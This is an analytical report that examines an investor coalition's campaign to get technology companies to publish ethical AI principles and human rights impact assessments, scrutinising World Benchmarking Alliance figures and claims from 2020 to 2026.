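Many more technology companies publish AI principles now than when the coalition started, but it is hard to tell how much of the increase the investors caused. Companies have disclosed very little in response to the harder requests of 2024, especially those for human rights impact assessments (HRIAs). Some of the most powerful companies have barely spoken to the investors.

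### How many companies publish AI principles

In the table below, the figures up to 2024 come from the coalition's two progress reports, in which the World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) tracks disclosure. The 2025 result comes from the WBA's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, published in January 2026.

| Assessment | Companies with AI principles | Companies assessed | Share |
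|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 14 | 100 | 14% |
| December 2021 | 20 (33 in later accounts) | 150 | 13% (22%) |
| Early 2023 | 44 | 200 | 22% |
| September 2023 | 52 | 200 | 26% |
| September 2024 | 71 | 200 | 36% |
| 2025 | 77 | 200 | 39% |

WBA's later figure of 33 for 2021 probably includes principles that its researchers had not recorded at the time. WBA's 2023 progress report lists the 52 companies that had principles and the year each adopted them. Twenty-one sets date from 2020 or earlier, close to the original count of 20. Another 14 date from 2021, but four of these belong to companies that WBA did not assess until 2023. Without those four, 31 of the 150 companies had principles by the end of 2021, close to the later figure of 33. The 2021 benchmark therefore seems to have missed most of the principles published that year, perhaps because the research had already closed.

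A difference in wording may also have contributed. The 20 companies had disclosed a commitment to abide by principles, whereas later counts include any company with public principles. In September 2023, only 24 of the 52 had a clearly stated commitment.

WBA found that 15 of the first 100 companies in its benchmark had ethical AI principles in December 2021, and 30 had them in early 2023. WBA presents this increase as following the coalition's formation in early 2022, but part of it probably came earlier, since the principles of Intel, Meta, Nvidia and Tencent, among others, date from 2021.

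### The Phase I result

The World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) reports as its main result for Phase I that 19 of the 44 companies approached published their first AI principles within a year and a half, but five of the 19 were not among those 44. WBA broke down the same number in its 2023 progress report. Fourteen of the companies came from the 2021 benchmark, as did all 44 targets. The other five (Capgemini, HPE, Juniper Networks, NXP and Panasonic) were new to the benchmark in 2023. They looked like new cases because WBA had not assessed them before, but all except Panasonic had adopted their principles in 2021.

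WBA also said that coalition members had led outreach to all 19. That is inconsistent with its later list of every company investors tried to engage between 2022 and 2025. Of the 17 companies with principles dated 2022 or 2023, the list includes 11, among them Alibaba, Nokia, Palantir and Verizon, but omits Cisco, Dell, Naspers, Panasonic, Xiaomi and Yandex.

Going by the published names, at most 11 of the 44 targets had new principles by September 2023. Others may have adopted principles before Phase I ended in February 2024, which could bring the total to 19, but WBA has not named the 19 companies.

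### Did the investors cause the increase?

The World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) has described the coalition's influence in different ways. In its early findings for 2023, it wrote only that the progress was "coinciding with" the engagement. By September of that year, it said the investors had "helped push" 14 companies to publish. In its 2025 progress report, it described "a clear and consistent correlation" between the companies investors chose and those that published new principles.

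Some companies also told the coalition privately that investor pressure had prompted their decision or sped it up. This is the most direct evidence of influence, but WBA does not say how many companies said so or which ones, and companies have some reason to overstate their shareholders' influence.

A rough comparison with other companies gives the claim some support. According to WBA's later figures, 117 of the 150 companies in the 2021 benchmark had no ethical AI principles when the coalition launched. If all 44 companies the coalition targeted were among them, up to 11 of the 44 (25%) had published principles by September 2023, compared with about 5 of the other 73 (7%). But some of the 11 may have published before investors first approached them. Investors also picked companies from their own portfolios, and companies with many sustainability-minded shareholders may have been more likely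 to publish anyway.

Companies had other strong reasons to publish AI principles at the time. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two months after the coalition launched, which set off a race to add generative AI to products and drew attention to its risks. In 2023 the European Parliament agreed its position on the AI Act and China brought in rules for generative AI. Any of these events could have led a company to publish without a letter from an investor.

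The World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) now gives more weight to governments. Its *Closing the workforce blind spot in corporate AI governance* (2026) compares disclosure by country and finds that 64% of the Japanese companies assessed have AI principles, against 18% of the Chinese ones. WBA suggests that Japan's early guidelines for business explain its lead, and that the AI Act supports fairly consistent uptake in the EU. It mentions investor pressure only as a possible influence on the better performers in the United States, along with the risk of lawsuits.

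Japan fits this explanation well. Six Japanese companies had principles in September 2023, and four of them (KDDI, NEC, NTT and Panasonic) are not on the coalition's list of targets. China fits it less well, since uptake there is low despite the 2023 rules. WBA's comparison by country also shows only a correlation.

A proper test would start with companies that had no AI principles on a given date and compare those that investors then approached with those they did not. The two groups would need to match on country, industry and size, because all three affect both the pressure a company faces and its chance of being chosen. Ideally, investors would approach companies in random order, so that those still waiting could serve as the comparison. WBA already has most of the data, since its benchmark covers more than 120 companies that investors have not approached, but it has not published the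 date of the first approach to each target.

Six of the nine companies that published principles for the first time in 2025 were targets of the coalition. HCL, Logitech, ServiceNow and Tele2 had replied to investors, but Analog Devices and MTN had not. That is 4 of the 52 targets that replied and 2 of the 25 that did not, or about 8% of each group. These figures show no sign that dialogue itself made a company more likely to publish, but the numbers are very small, many targets already had principles, and an unanswered letter may still have had an effect.

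### Which companies answered

By the end of November 2025, 52 of 76 companies (68%) had responded to investors, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance, and 31 had agreed to a meeting. The response rate has hardly changed since the coalition's first year, when 28 of 44 companies (64%) responded. PRI gave lower numbers in its account of the coalition's 2025 award, reporting that 37 companies had replied to letters and 26 dialogues were active. PRI may have used older data or a narrower definition.

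WBA counts a company as responsive even if it only acknowledged a message. This is why its table marks Amazon and Alphabet as responsive, although the text says they avoid dialogue. The table also marks Grab, a Singaporean ride-hailing company, as responsive, while the text calls Grab and its Chinese competitor DiDi "unresponsive or uninterested". Without Amazon, Alphabet and Grab, 49 responsive companies remain.

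The same three companies may explain part of another mismatch. In the text, 19 companies dealt only with WBA's researchers and 17 only with investors, but the totals in the table are 16 and 18. Moving Amazon, Alphabet and Grab into the table's group that dealt only with researchers would raise that total to 19. The difference between 17 and 18 remains unexplained.

Microsoft was the most open of the largest US cloud companies, sharing detailed information and giving investors access to its Chief Responsible AI Officer. It has had AI principles since 2016, so it also needed the least persuading on the coalition's original request. The other large US cloud companies offered no more than a brief acknowledgement during Phase II, and some had become less willing to talk over time. Apple, Meta and Nvidia count as unresponsive. Alibaba and Tencent were generally more open than the US platforms.

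The silence of the largest companies limits what the coalition can achieve, because many other firms build their products on those companies' models, chips and cloud services. Size seems to affect whom a company deals with. Companies that dealt only with WBA's researchers had, on average, twice the revenue of those that dealt only with investors, although a few very large companies account for most of the gap.

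A reply to investors is also a poor guide to what a company discloses. ASML, SK Hynix, TSMC and Uber all replied, yet none had public AI principles in January 2026. Deutsche Telekom counts as unresponsive, but it was one of three companies to get full marks when WBA tried out a new AI indicator in 2023. In 2026 it was the only one of the 200 companies to state explicitly that AI may displace jobs.

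### The January 2026 benchmark

WBA released its next full results the week before the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The results showed that nine companies published AI principles for the first time in 2025, down from 19 in 2024. Some slowing was likely because fewer companies were left without principles, but the share of those without principles that published them also fell, from about 13% in 2024 to about 7% in 2025.

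Adding nine companies to the 71 of 2024 should give 80, but the World Benchmarking Alliance reports 77 and does not explain the difference. Some companies may have withdrawn their principles or stopped meeting the test.

The slowdown came when the coalition was larger than ever and approaching more companies. This counts against the idea that investor pressure was the main cause of the earlier rise, but it isn't decisive, because by then the coalition was asking for more than principles and the companies still without them may have been the hardest to persuade. WBA also warned in its 2025 progress report that weaker regulation in the United States and the EU was reducing the pressure on companies.

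Disclosure on the coalition's newer requests appears to have declined. The table compares the January 2026 results with those in the World Benchmarking Alliance's *New data on ethical AI to ring in the Global Digital Compact* (2024).

| Companies, out of 200, that disclosed | September 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI principles | 71 | 77 |
| Principles that include human rights | 38 | 41 |
| How they govern AI | 41 | 24 |
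| HRIAs of their AI | 16 | 0 |

WBA changed the test, so the last two rows do not show a real decline. In 2024 it looked for a governance structure, such as an ethics committee, and for any human rights impact assessment (HRIA) focused on AI. WBA's *Digital Inclusion Benchmark 2026 Methodology* (2024) instead bases the test on whether a company discloses its AI governance mechanisms and carries out HRIAs for the AI systems it develops or uses. WBA then looked for proof that the HRIAs were comprehensive. Companies that claimed to carry them out rarely disclosed which AI functions the assessments covered, which groups of people might be affected, or what the findings were.

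The stricter test also explains how WBA could praise Microsoft's published HRIA in December 2025 and report a month later that no company had shown a comprehensive one. Microsoft's study covers only technology it licenses to law enforcement agencies. WBA says the study "comes close" to the new standard and that no other company's does. WBA goes too far in the summary at the top of its January article when it says that no company discloses the results of its HRIAs, because Microsoft did publish findings.

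The World Benchmarking Alliance found that nearly 60% of the companies met none of its five criteria on AI, and fewer than 13% met more than half. *The Social Dimensions of Responsible AI Deployment* (2026), by Candriam's fellow co-lead Amundi, cites similar findings from the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO: only 13% of companies disclosed a policy to ensure human oversight of AI, and 2.3% had a dedicated complaints mechanism. The Thomson Reuters Foundation is a civil society member of the coalition, so this dataset is separate from the Alliance's but not independent of the coalition.

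Amundi argues that most of the social risk in an investor's portfolio lies with the many companies that use AI in their ordinary business, rather than the few that develop it. This could change which companies investors talk to. The coalition draws its targets from a benchmark of technology companies, so it cannot engage most of the companies that use AI.

### Escalation and Candriam's votes

In the 2025 progress report, the World Benchmarking Alliance concluded that the coalition needed to do more than talk. It proposed three kinds of escalation: formal dialogue with boards, public naming of companies that do not respond, and shareholder resolutions where a powerful company is secretive and there is clear evidence of risk or harm.

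WBA took one of these steps in the report by publishing the table of who had and had not responded. Approaching boards would let investors bypass investor relations staff, who can often keep them away from a company's human rights experts. For chip makers, WBA suggested working through trade associations. The US Semiconductor Industry Association published ethical guidelines on surveillance and policing in 2021, and could do something similar for AI.

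Resolutions are the hardest area for the coalition to act on as a group, because each member votes independently. A vote by Candriam on a resolution about AI may serve the coalition's aims, but it is not a result of the coalition's work. WBA also warned that open coordination between shareholders and campaign groups can backfire where regulators are hostile to collective pressure, and recommended that the two pursue the same goals in parallel instead.

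### Awards and the 2026 statement

The coalition won two awards in 2025. In September, PRI gave it the human rights prize in its Recognition for Action category, and the World Benchmarking Alliance's *WBA wins recognition at the PRI Awards 2025* (2025) names Candriam among the four co-leads. In December, it won the International Corporate Governance Network's Excellence in Stewardship Award, for which it had been shortlisted the year before. Both awards went to the coalition as a whole. They show that investors think well of it, but not that companies changed because of it. Both also came before the disappointing results of January 2026.

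By July 2026 the position on HRIAs had not improved. *AI governance at a crossroads* (2026), by the World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA), repeated that no company had provided evidence of a comprehensive assessment and called on governments taking part in the UN's dialogue on AI governance to consider requiring them. WBA is also developing a new assessment framework that will treat responsible AI mainly as a social issue, which may make future figures harder to compare with those since 2020.

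The coalition has since issued a new request to companies, its third investor statement after those of 2022 and 2024. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Latest insights* page lists it as the "2026 CIC for Ethical AI Investor Statement", near items from September 2026.
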